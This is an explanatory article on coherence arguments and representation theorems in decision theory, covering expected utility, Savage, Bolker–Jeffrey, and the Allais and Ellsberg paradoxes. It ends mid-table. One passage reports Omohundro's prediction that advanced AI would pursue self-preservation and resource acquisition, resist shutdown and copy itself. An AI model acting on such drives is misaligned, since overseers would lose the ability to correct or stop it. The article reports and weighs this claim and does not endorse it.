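# Coherence arguments for expected-utility agents, and whether they favour Bayesian theories of agency

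## What a coherence argument claims

In decision theory, a coherence argument is an argument that an agent should choose, or will choose, as an expected-utility agent does, because an agent that chooses in any other way risks ending up with options that are worse by its own standards. An agent is anything that weighs options and picks among them, such as a person, a company or a computer program. An expected-utility agent chooses as though it had a number for how much it wants each possible outcome and a probability for each outcome given each option, and took the option with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers, even if it never calculates that average.

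Expected utility theory is the prevailing theory of how to choose means to given ends, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). Coherence arguments are among the main reasons people give for it. Since 2007, writers on AI have also used these arguments to predict how highly capable machines would behave.

### The basic concepts

Decision theorists usually start from weak preference ("at least as good as") and define strict preference and indifference in terms of it. A person strictly prefers tea to coffee if she ranks tea at least as high as coffee but does not rank coffee at least as high as tea. She is indifferent between two identical ten-dollar notes because she ranks each at least as high as the other.

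There is less agreement about what a preference is. Many economists take it to be a disposition to choose, while most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), treat it as a judgement that explains the choice. On the first view, anyone who has to pick something therefore has a preference or is indifferent, whereas on the second she may pick without having either attitude.

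A lottery is an option that leads to different outcomes with stated probabilities. A raffle ticket is one, and so is going out without an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent.

Utility is a number that represents how much an agent wants an outcome. Giving tea a 2 and coffee a 1 records only their order, but choosing among lotteries also depends on the distances between outcomes. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, used lotteries to measure those distances. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and we give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. Bangkok's utility is that of the lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam that she likes exactly as much as Bangkok. If that lottery has a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75. The zero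 and the unit are arbitrary. On a scale from 1 to 5, Bangkok has a utility of 4, and the traveller's choices stay the same.

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Credences and utilities together let us calculate expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* does this for a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Her credence in rain is 0.6, meaning she thinks rain somewhat more likely than not. Her utilities are 5 for being dry but carrying an umbrella, 0 for being wet, and 10 for being dry with free hands.

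- Take the umbrella: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5
- Leave it at home: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

So she should take it. A second walker ranks the three outcomes in the same order but gives them utilities of 4, 2 and 8. For him, taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so he should leave it.

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a credence when evidence comes in. Say the second walker sees dark clouds, which he expects on 90 per cent of rainy days and 30 per cent of dry ones. His new credence in rain is the old one multiplied by the probability of clouds given rain, divided by the overall probability of clouds: (0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4), or about 0.82. Leaving the umbrella is now worth only about 3.1 to him, so he should take it after all.

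The last concept is the dominated strategy, which is worse than some alternative in at least one respect the agent cares about and better in none. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives a simple example in his essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange. If she had refused every trade, she would have had three more apples and the same number of oranges. As long as apples are worth something to her, she has done worse than she could have, however she values them against oranges.

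### The argument in outline

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), set out the version common in writing on AI roughly like this:

1. Coherence theorems show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless one can represent it as maximizing expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
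3. So one will be able to represent sufficiently advanced artificial agents as maximizing expected utility.

In the first premise, "liable" means only that for every agent that is not an expected-utility maximiser, there is at least one situation in which it would choose a dominated strategy. That situation may never come up, but this is a separate objection, which Thornley does not press.

"Represent" is weak in another way, as Yudkowsky's example of a hospital administrator illustrates. The administrator has a fixed budget and cares only about the number of lives he saves. He can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one life, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he could have saved more people for less. But if no rearrangement of his budget would save more lives, his spending fits some constant price per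 life, apart from complications about purchases too large for the money he has left. He need not have a price in mind, and he may find the idea offensive. Suppose he took every option below $500,000 a life, refused every option above $600,000, and had no options in between. Then a price of $510,000 describes his choices as well as one of $590,000.

This example derived a conclusion with a number in it from a qualitative premise (waste no lives). A coherence argument does the same on a larger scale, deriving a utility function and a set of credences from "do not give up what you want for nothing".

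### Where the argument comes from

The mathematics is older than its use in AI. Ramsey proposed in 1926 that suitable axioms on a person's preferences would yield both her probabilities and her utilities, though he never gave a full proof. In the 1930s Bruno de Finetti derived the laws of probability from the requirement that a bettor avoid a sure loss. Von Neumann and Morgenstern (1944) took probabilities as given and derived utilities. Leonard Savage derived both in 1954, and his version became far better known than Ramsey's. Separately, in the 1940s, Abraham Wald studied which rules for acting on data no other rule dominates, and arrived at rules of a Bayesian kind.

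Thornley traces the AI version to *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007). In that paper, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that self-improving systems will converge on an architecture taken from von Neumann's economics and acquire four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he warned that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off and try to copy itself onto other machines unless its designers took great care. These predictions are why the question of which axioms an agent obeys has attracted so much attention in AI safety. Writers who accept the coherence argument's conclusion typically go on to say that expected-utility agents will pursue goals, gather power and resist attempts to change them.

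Yudkowsky's essay was another influential statement of the case, and he is more open about its gaps than many who cite it. In a footnote, he describes his demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist. For the real argument, he refers readers to Wald's result, which he says he does not know how to reduce to a simple demonstration.

### Three kinds of result

Much of the confusion over the first premise comes from running together three different kinds of result.

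A representation theorem shows that preferences satisfying certain axioms can be represented numerically. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences among lotteries satisfy four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries exactly as the agent does. An agent that violates one of the axioms is therefore not an expected-utility agent, but the theorem gives no reason to think that it will incur a loss as a result.

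Dominance results start from the avoidance of loss. The best known concern Dutch books, which are sets of bets that an agent finds acceptable individually but that together guarantee a loss. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain and also 0.6 in no rain will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry. She spends $1.20 and collects $1 whatever the weather. She can avoid such sets of bets only if her credences obey the laws of probability. This constrains her beliefs, but it does not settle what she wants or whether her preferences are ordered.

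A money-pump argument is a reason to accept one of the axioms. It describes a sequence of trades, each permitted by the agent's preferences, that leaves the agent with something worse than it could have kept. Yudkowsky imagines a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Holding a mushroom slice, the diner pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then accepts free swaps to onion and back to mushroom, and ends up with the original slice and one penny less. The example is meant to show that preferences should not be cyclic. Thornley stresses that such an argument depends on assumptions about how the agent trades, which an opponent can deny, so it is not a theorem.

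The main results compare as follows.

| Result | What it assumes | What it yields | Dominated strategies mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Known probabilities; four axioms on preferences among lotteries | A utility function | No |
| Savage's theorem | A longer list of axioms on preferences among acts with uncertain results | Credences and a utility function | No |
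| Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Axioms on preferences among propositions | Credences and utilities together | No |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent that bets in line with its credences | Credences that obey the laws of probability, and updating by Bayes' rule | Yes |
| Cox's theorem | Axioms on degrees of belief | Degrees of belief that behave like probabilities | No |
| Complete class theorem (Wald) | Preferences that are already complete and transitive | Undominated policies maximize expected utility for some set of probabilities | Yes |
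| Money-pump arguments | An agent that foresees the trades on offer and makes those its preferences permit | A reason to accept a particular axiom | Yes |

(Completeness requires that of any two options the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them; transitivity requires that if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then it ranks A at least as high as C.)

None of the results in the table derives both credences and a utility function from the avoidance of dominated strategies alone. Savage's theorem delivers both but starts from axioms. Wald's theorem comes closest to the first premise, but it applies only to an agent whose preferences are already orderly. Defending the premise therefore requires money-pump arguments to establish the axioms and a representation theorem to derive a numerical representation from them. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson offered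 a money-pump argument for each of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in a 2022 book. If any one of those arguments fails, the first premise loses its support.

Thornley concludes that there are no coherence theorems, by which he means theorems that state the first premise. A commenter on his post objected that the term properly covers any proof that an agent which follows certain principles will have a certain property. This looser usage is convenient, since people do call all these theorems coherence theorems, but adopting it does not prove the premise.

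### Three readings of the conclusion

Philosophers and decision theorists have mostly wanted coherence arguments to show how one ought to choose. On Gustafsson's view, preferences are irrational if they would force an agent into a sure loss in some imaginable series of trades, even if no one ever proposes those trades. If the theory is about how one ought to choose, people's failure to follow it doesn't count against it either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, expected utility theory makes faulty predictions about people in many real-life situations, but this does not settle how they should decide.

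Writers on AI usually want to predict how capable agents will behave, and showing that an incoherent agent could suffer a loss is not enough for that. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, points out that a flaw which exposes an agent to loss can persist. To correct itself, the agent would have to be able to detect the flaw, face a realistic enough chance of loss to bother with it, take that loss as a reason to change, and have the power to alter its own preferences. Yudkowsky's prediction is more guarded than the three-line argument suggests. He says that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, and claims only that a sufficiently advanced machine would by default look at least approximately coherent to humans, because they would be unable to spot its mistakes.

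The remaining reading is about which formal framework researchers should use to study agency. The candidate is the Bayesian framework, which models an agent as having probabilistic credences, updating them by Bayes' rule and maximizing expected utility. Yudkowsky recommends expected utility partly on the ground that no rival has a comparable family of theorems behind it. A researcher can judge this reading differently from the other two. They might use the Bayesian framework as a convenient idealization while doubting that any real agent fits it. Or they might accept expected utility as the standard of ideal choice but prefer a different theory for studying agents with limited time and memory, since a proof about ideal agents may be of little help there.

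## Expected utility when the probabilities are known: the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers choices in which the agent knows the probability of each outcome, as a gambler does at a fair roulette wheel. Economists call this choice under risk. Stefánsson extends the term in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* to cases in which a person does not know the probabilities but thinks it appropriate to act as if she did.

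The traveller's utility of 0.75 for Bangkok depends on the assumption that she values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. The theorem replaces that assumption with four conditions on her preferences.

### The four axioms

The notation A ≽ B means that the agent ranks A at least as high as B, A ≻ B means that it strictly prefers A, and A ~ B means that it is indifferent between them. The lottery pA + (1 − p)B yields A with probability p and B otherwise. A and B can each be an outcome or another lottery.

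| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≽ B or B ≽ A | Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | The ranking carries over from one pair to the next |
| Independence | For 0 < p ≤ 1: A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C | Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which the agent prefers |
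| Continuity | If A ≽ B ≽ C, then B ~ pA + (1 − p)C for some p from 0 to 1 | If B lies between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B |

Completeness rules out preferential gaps. The usual defence of Transitivity is that cyclic preferences expose an agent to loss. Under Independence, someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer, on a coin toss, "tea on heads, water on tails" to "coffee on heads, water on tails", because the two offers differ only on heads.

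The theorem needs the "if and only if" in Independence. The entry *Decision Theory* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives only the forward half, that A ≽ B implies the same ranking of the mixtures. Suppose an agent's only possible outcomes are a holiday and no holiday. It strictly prefers a certain holiday to every other lottery but is indifferent among the rest, so it considers a 99 per cent chance of the holiday no better than no chance. This agent satisfies the forward half and the other three axioms, yet no utility function fits its preferences.

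Continuity implies that an agent will risk any outcome, however bad, for any gain, however modest, if the risk is small enough. Many people say they would not accept any risk of death for $10, but according to the encyclopedia, the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 note, despite the tiny risk that a car will kill them. Other violations are harder to explain away. Someone who holds that killing an innocent person is wrong whatever else is at stake may refuse to accept any chance of it for any benefit. Pascal's wager also violates the axiom, because it gives eternal life infinite value.

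### The theorem and how the proof works

An agent's preferences among lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, assigning a number to each outcome, such that

A ≽ B if and only if EU(A) ≥ EU(B).

The expected utility of a lottery L with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ is EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

It is easy to prove that an agent who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms. Completeness and Transitivity hold because real numbers are ordered, and Continuity holds because any number between two others is a weighted average of them. Independence holds because p·EU(A) + (1 − p)·EU(C) and p·EU(B) + (1 − p)·EU(C) have the same C term, so the comparison between them depends only on A and B.

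The proof of the other direction constructs u from the axioms. Suppose a traveller likes a beach holiday best, then a city trip, then staying home. We can give the beach a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0.

When gambles can end only in the beach or home, Independence implies that she prefers whichever gives the better chance of the beach. For example, a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the beach and one with a 70 per cent chance both include 70 chances in 100 of the beach and 20 of home. They differ only in the remaining 10, where the first gives the beach and the second gives home. She prefers the beach, so she prefers the first gamble. Her chance of the beach can therefore serve as the utility of any such gamble.

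Continuity implies that she is indifferent between the city trip and one of these gambles. Suppose it is the one with a 70 per cent chance of the beach. She would prefer the gamble if the chance were higher and the city trip if it were lower, so 0.7 is the only probability that makes her indifferent. It becomes the city trip's utility.

Now offer her a raffle ticket with a 50 per cent chance of the city trip, a 30 per cent chance of the beach and a 20 per cent chance of home. Independence allows us to replace the city trip with the 70 per cent gamble, leaving the rest of the ticket alone, and she will like the new ticket exactly as much as the old one. The beach can now come up directly, with probability 0.3, or through the gamble, with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. In total she has a 65 per cent chance of the beach and otherwise stays home, so the ticket's utility is 0.65. That is the weighted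 average of the utilities of its prizes:

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65

A ticket with a 90 per cent chance of the city trip and a 10 per cent chance of home comes to 0.63 by the same method, so she prefers the first ticket. With more outcomes, she still replaces each prize with a gamble on the best and worst outcomes that she likes as much as the prize, then adds up the chances of the best outcome.

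Adding up the chances requires the further assumption that she cares about the final probabilities and not about how many draws produce them. Someone who enjoys the suspense of a second draw violates this assumption. The theorem also requires her to have preferences among all possible mixtures of the outcomes, including many that no one will ever offer her.

### What the numbers mean

As on the Bangkok scale, the zero and the unit are arbitrary. If we multiply each utility by 20 and add 10, home becomes 10, the city trip 24 and the beach 30, and the expected utility of every lottery changes in the same way. The changes that preserve her ranking of lotteries are exactly those of the form u′ = a·u + b, with a greater than zero.

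We convert degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit in the same way, by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. Squaring the traveller's utilities keeps the three outcomes in order but lowers the city trip's utility from 0.7 to 0.49. She would then appear to prefer a 60 per cent chance of the beach to the city trip, when in fact she prefers the city trip. On every permitted scale, the city trip lies 70 per cent of the way from home to the beach. But the beach has three times the utility of home on the scale from 10 to 30, and not on the scale from 0 to 1.

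The theorem doesn't show that the traveller wants the city trip 70 per cent as intensely as the beach, with home as the zero point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two coffee lovers who would each rather have one cup than toss a coin for two cups or none. One cannot tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy a second cup as much as the first but is reluctant to gamble with a guaranteed one. If we represent both as expected-utility agents, the second cup must add less utility than the first for both of them. For the drinker who would enjoy both cups equally, this difference reflects her caution about risk, not how much she enjoys coffee.

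The numbers also can't be compared between people. Two travellers may both give the city trip 0.7, even though one would be thrilled to go to the beach and the other considers it only the least bad option.

Economists disagreed about this from early on. According to *Expected utility* (2002), Savage warned against confusing von Neumann–Morgenstern utility with the older notion of utility in riskless situations, and Kenneth Arrow thought that measuring utility on such a scale without risk was meaningless. HET Website's *The Early Debates* likewise calls it misleading to treat the new utility as a measure of preferences. Maurice Allais held instead that utility corresponds to something real in a person's mind. One can accept the theorem and side with Allais, but only by adding the premise that a person values a gamble at the average strength of her desire for its prizes, which is false of the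 cautious coffee drinker.

### The Allais choices

In 1953 Allais published a pair of choices that became the best-known objection to Independence. His prizes were 100 million and 500 million francs, and later experimenters used $1 million and $5 million. We can describe the choices using a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
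| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

The first choice is between A, $1 million for sure, and B, which offers an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between C, an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, and D, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Many people choose A over B and D over C.

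Anyone with both strict preferences violates Independence. Let G be a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing.

- A = 0.11($1m) + 0.89($1m) and B = 0.11G + 0.89($1m), so A ≻ B requires $1m ≻ G.
- C = 0.11($1m) + 0.89($0) and D = 0.11G + 0.89($0), so D ≻ C requires G ≻ $1m.

Even extreme caution about money cannot make these two preferences consistent with expected utility. If we set the utility of receiving nothing to 0, the first preference requires 0.11·u($1m) to be greater than 0.10·u($5m), and the second requires it to be smaller.

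### How often people choose this way

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most people prefer A and D. However, *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) re-analysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and concluded that the paradox is "a fragile empirical finding".

The Allais pattern is common when the prizes are large and hypothetical. In a 1989 experiment with hypothetical millions, 43.6 per cent of 236 people showed the pattern, 6.8 per cent made the reverse pair of choices (B and C), and the rest chose consistently with expected utility. In Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's well-known 1979 version, which used smaller hypothetical prizes, 58.7 per cent of 75 people showed the Allais pattern and nobody showed the reverse. If people chose at random, each pattern would appear about a quarter of the time, so the imbalance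 between the two is better evidence that the violations are systematic than their total number is.

The pattern often fades when the prizes are small. Blavatskyy and colleagues cite a 2012 laboratory study in which only 6 of 74 people playing for small real sums, and 4 of 79 people considering small imaginary ones, violated expected utility in either direction. But in a 1991 experiment with real money and a top prize worth about $26, 35.6 per cent of 160 people still showed the Allais pattern and 8.8 per cent showed the reverse.

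Violations are also less frequent when experimenters describe the options as two-stage lotteries, which Blavatskyy and colleagues think makes the problem easier to work through. They also point out that chances of 11 and 10 per cent look nearly the same, which may draw people towards the bigger prize in the second choice. When experimenters move probability in equal parts from the middle prize to the highest and the lowest, the reverse pattern tends to become more common than the Allais pattern. So some Allais choices probably come from people simplifying awkward arithmetic. But that can't be the whole explanation, because people also give reasons for choosing this way.

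### Is the pattern irrational?

The usual reason is that going home with nothing is worse when you could have had $1 million for certain. In the second choice you would probably get nothing anyway, so a slightly higher risk of that seems worth taking for the chance of $5 million.

One way to defend this reasoning is to keep Independence and redescribe the prizes. If B loses, the result is "nothing, and regret at having turned down a sure million", whereas if D loses it is merely "nothing". These are different outcomes, so G is no longer the same gamble in the two choices and the contradiction disappears. But the same move could explain away any violation by finding some difference between outcomes that look alike, and any preferences would then be compatible with expected utility theory. The philosopher John Broome and others have therefore looked for rules about which differences a person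 may reasonably care about. Redescribing the prizes also creates a technical difficulty, because the theorem requires preferences among all mixtures of the outcomes. The agent would have to rank lotteries that yield regret at turning down a sure million even when no sure million was on offer.

Other defenders give up Independence. Allais argued that people may reasonably care about the spread of a gamble's results as well as their average utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory in which an agent may give extra weight to the worse results.

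The main argument for the axiom uses the table of tickets. If one of tickets 12–100 comes up, A and B pay the same, and so do C and D. If one of tickets 1–11 comes up, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. So whichever ticket comes up, the choice between A and B makes the same difference as the choice between C and D. Savage and the economist Paul Samuelson were among those who found a principle of this kind compelling. Its defenders add that people who reject it may turn down free information or make plans they later abandon.

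The ticket argument is strong against someone who cares only about what she ends up with, but weaker against someone who cares about the gamble as a whole, including whether it guarantees her something. To call her irrational, we would need a reason why only the final results should matter to her. The axiom assumes that only they matter, without giving a reason.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem takes the probabilities as given, and von Neumann and Morgenstern read them as objective chances, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit has, at best, weather statistics for the region. The theorem does not help her decide how far to trust them or whether they apply today. She can use it only once she has settled on a probability of bad weather.

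The theorem also does not show that breaking an axiom leads to a loss, as Thornley emphasizes. The Allais choices break an axiom without causing one. Suppose a single draw settles both choices. Someone who takes A and D receives $6 million if one of tickets 2–11 comes up and $1 million otherwise. No other pair of choices pays at least as much on every ticket and more on some, and B and C together pay exactly the same on every ticket.

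## Deriving probabilities and utilities together: Savage, Bolker and Jeffrey

The mountaineer with only regional weather statistics needs a probability of bad weather before she can use von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage showed that if her preferences satisfy certain postulates, they determine both her probability of bad weather and her utilities.

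### States, outcomes and acts

In Savage's theory, a state is a description of everything outside the agent's control that affects what happens to her, such as tomorrow's weather. An outcome is anything she cares about that may happen to her. An act assigns an outcome to each state, so each row of this table is an act.

| Act | Storm | Clear weather |
|---|---|---|
| Climb | Caught in a storm | Reaches the summit |
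| Stay | A day in the hut | A day in the hut |

Savage requires an agent to have preferences among all acts, where an act is any way of assigning an outcome to each state. This includes acts she could never choose. With two states and three outcomes there are nine acts, and three of them have her caught in a storm when the weather is clear.

Savage also restricts how the agent may describe the problem. Her choice must not affect how likely the states are. As Bradley points out in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2015), people with fire insurance may become careless, so "fire" and "no fire" cannot serve as the states when someone is deciding whether to buy it. An outcome must also be equally desirable in every state. Income does not meet this condition if money matters more to her when she is ill. Savage's remedy was to include everything that matters to her in the description of each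 outcome. Nobody can do this for a real decision, and he allowed rougher descriptions as long as they meet the same conditions.

### The postulates

| Postulate | In plain words |
|---|---|
| 1. Ordering | Her preferences among acts are complete and transitive |
| 2. Sure-thing principle | If two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states make no difference to which act she prefers |
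| 3. State independence | If she prefers one outcome to another, she also prefers it given any event that she does not treat as impossible |
| 4. Comparative probability | Which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the prize |
| 5. Non-triviality | She prefers at least one act to another |
| 6. Small events | If she prefers one act to another, she can divide the states into finitely many events so unlikely that changing what either act yields in any one of them, to any outcome at all, leaves her preference as it was |

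A seventh postulate extends the theorem to acts with infinitely many possible outcomes.

The full sure-thing principle applies to two acts that have the same outcome as each other in every state outside some event E. If the agent prefers the first act, she must still prefer it when those shared outcomes are replaced with any others, as long as the replacement is the same in both acts. Suppose the mountaineer is deciding whether to pack a rope or an ice axe, and she will spend the day in the hut if there is a storm. Whether the hut serves hot soup or only bread should not affect which she packs.

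This is the same idea as Independence, with events in place of known probabilities. The Allais choices violate it too, since we can treat the numbered tickets as states.

### From bets to probabilities

Suppose we offer the mountaineer a choice between two free bets. One pays $100 if there is a storm tomorrow, and the other pays $100 if the morning bus is late. She would rather have $100 than nothing, and the bets differ only in which event they pay on. If she takes the first, we can infer that she thinks a storm is more likely than a late bus. Postulate 4 ensures that she would make the same choice if the prize were a bottle of wine.

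To turn comparisons into numbers, we need events that she considers equally likely. Say we draw one of 100 numbered tickets, and she does not mind which number she bets on. If she would rather bet on a storm than on tickets 1–29, but would rather bet on tickets 1–31 than on a storm, her probability of a storm is between 0.29 and 0.31. Postulate 6 guarantees that she can divide the states finely enough to narrow this range as much as we like, so it requires infinitely many states.

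If the probability is 0.3, climbing amounts to a lottery with a 30 per cent chance of being caught in a storm and a 70 per cent chance of reaching the summit. Savage could then derive her utilities using the von Neumann–Morgenstern construction.

The theorem is that preferences satisfying the postulates have a probability function P and a utility function u such that the agent ranks acts by expected utility. If an act yields outcome x₁ in event E₁, x₂ in event E₂ and so on, its expected utility is

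P(E₁)u(x₁) + … + P(Eₙ)u(xₙ).

The probability function is unique, and the utility function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, as before. Both claims assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state.

### Are the postulates requirements of rationality?

The conclusion that a rational agent must choose this way follows only if each postulate is either a requirement of rationality or a harmless technical assumption. According to Bradley, the philosopher Patrick Suppes counted only postulates 5 and 6 as technical, and the philosopher James Joyce added completeness and the demand for preferences among all possible acts. Bradley himself thinks only transitivity and the sure-thing principle are clearly candidates for principles of rational preference.

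Postulate 3 is hard to defend if the agent must also have preferences among all acts. Someone may prefer £100 to a case of wine, but prefer the wine if inflation is high. We could restore the postulate by redescribing the first outcome as "£100 when inflation is low". But she would then need preferences about acts that yield this outcome when inflation is high, and such acts are impossible.

The economist Robert Aumann raised an objection of this kind in a 1971 letter to Savage. Savage replied that impossible acts are like construction lines in geometry, and that a person can say whether an act would be attractive even if nobody could perform it. He also suggested that outcomes are ultimately experiences, whose value would not depend on the state of the world. Bradley finds neither reply convincing. He says that he generally prefers being amused to being sad, but not if a close friend has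 died. A life insurance policy pays out only if the holder is dead, so Savage's theory would require her to evaluate "paid and dead" in states where she is alive.

### The Ellsberg urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a pattern of choices that no single probability function fits. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random.

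| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $100 | nothing | nothing |
| L2 | nothing | $100 | nothing |
| L3 | $100 | nothing | $100 |
| L4 | nothing | $100 | $100 |

Most people prefer L1 to L2, and L4 to L3. If they choose by expected utility, the first preference requires P(red) > P(black). The second requires P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and so P(black) > P(red). Caution about money cannot explain these preferences, because every bet has the same two prizes. A suspicion that the urn holds few black balls cannot explain them either, because it would be a reason to choose L3 over L4.

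The pattern also violates the sure-thing principle. L1 and L2 both pay nothing on yellow, whereas L3 and L4 both pay $100, and changing this shared prize reverses the preference.

People seem to prefer known odds to unknown ones. L1 has a 1/3 chance of winning and L4 a 2/3 chance, while the chance of winning L2 could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3 and that of winning L3 anywhere from 1/3 to 1. Bradley reports that most supporters of Savage consider the preferences irrational, while others take them as evidence that rational people need not have probabilistic credences when they know so little. Someone who holds both L1 and L4 receives exactly $100 whichever ball is drawn, as does someone who holds both L2 and L3, so the pattern by itself costs no money, as with the Allais choices. Some decision rules that don't use a single probability function allow the pattern, as a later section explains.

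### When utility depends on the state

Even if an agent satisfies every postulate, her choices do not reveal her credences unless we assume something about her utilities. We can see this with the first walker, whose credence in rain is 0.6 and whose utilities are 5 for carrying an umbrella, 0 for getting wet and 10 for staying dry with free hands.

We can now triple her utilities in the rainy state and divide the probability of rain by three, to get 0.2. This and the 0.4 probability of no rain add to only 0.6, so we divide both by 0.6, giving 1/3 for rain and 2/3 for no rain.

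- Take the umbrella: 1/3 × 15 + 2/3 × 5 = 8.33
- Leave it at home: 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 10 = 6.67

These are the old values, 5 and 4, divided by 0.6. The value of every other option she could face is also divided by 0.6, so her choices stay the same. They fit someone who thinks rain fairly likely and cares equally about both states, but they also fit someone who thinks rain fairly unlikely and cares three times as much about what happens when it rains.

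In general, we can choose any positive factor k(s) for each state s, multiply the utilities in that state by k(s), divide its probability by k(s), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With finitely many states, as Bradley notes, we could even give every state the same probability and adjust the utilities to compensate.

Evidence about the weather does not help us decide between the two descriptions. If she sees the dark clouds from the earlier example, her probability of rain rises from 0.6 to about 0.82 on the first description and from 1/3 to 0.6 on the second. On both descriptions, taking the umbrella is then worth 2.75 times as much as leaving it.

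Savage's theorem selects the first description because it requires an outcome to have the same utility in every state. Postulate 3 does not justify this requirement, because it concerns only the order of the outcomes, and tripling all the utilities in the rainy state leaves that order unchanged. The probability function is therefore unique only given a convention about utility. If the second description is true, the first still predicts the walker's choices but is wrong about her credence.

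Her choices do fix the product of probability and utility in each state, up to a common scale. In *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, Zaffalon and Miranda (2015) therefore work with joint probability–utility functions, and separate the two by adding an axiom of state independence.

An economist may have good reason to adopt the convention if it is the simplest way to describe the walker, but its simplicity does not make it true of her. It would be better to find out by other means, perhaps by asking her, whether she cares more about rainy days. Then, however, we would no longer be deriving her credences from her preferences alone.

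### Bolker and Jeffrey's version

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided impossible acts by dropping the division between states, outcomes and acts. In his theory, people have beliefs and desires about propositions, which are claims that may be true or false. "It will rain" is a state for a farmer and an outcome for someone who believes his rain dance works. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory.

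The desirability of a proposition measures how welcome it would be to learn that it is true. If A and B cannot both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities:

Des(A or B) = [P(A)Des(A) + P(B)Des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose a football fan gives a win a desirability of 2 and a probability of 1/4, and a draw a desirability of 0 and a probability of 1/2. If she hears only that her team did not lose, the desirability of the news is (1/4 × 2 + 1/2 × 0) / (3/4) = 2/3. That is a third of the way from a draw to a win, because she considers a draw twice as likely. We can therefore learn about the relative probabilities of A and B from where the desirability of "A or B" falls between theirs.

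Bolker's main conditions on preferences follow this pattern. The preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, and "A or B" must not rank above both A and B or below both. Another condition uses a test of equal probability. If the fan ranks A and B equally but C differently, and is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", she must consider A and B equally likely. She must then remain indifferent if C is replaced with any other proposition incompatible with both A and B. Finally, she must be able to divide the propositions indefinitely into more detailed ones.

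This theory does not need acts that yield an outcome in a state where that outcome is impossible. It also allows the value of income to depend on health, and the probability of a fire to depend on whether the owner is insured. The drawback is that preferences usually no longer determine the probabilities, even with the averaging rule. Here are two descriptions of the same fan.

| Proposition | Probability (first) | Desirability (first) | Probability (second) | Desirability (second) |
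|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 1/4 | 2 | 3/8 | 4/3 |
| Draw | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Loss | 1/4 | −2 | 1/8 | −4 |
| Win or draw | 3/4 | 2/3 | 7/8 | 4/7 |
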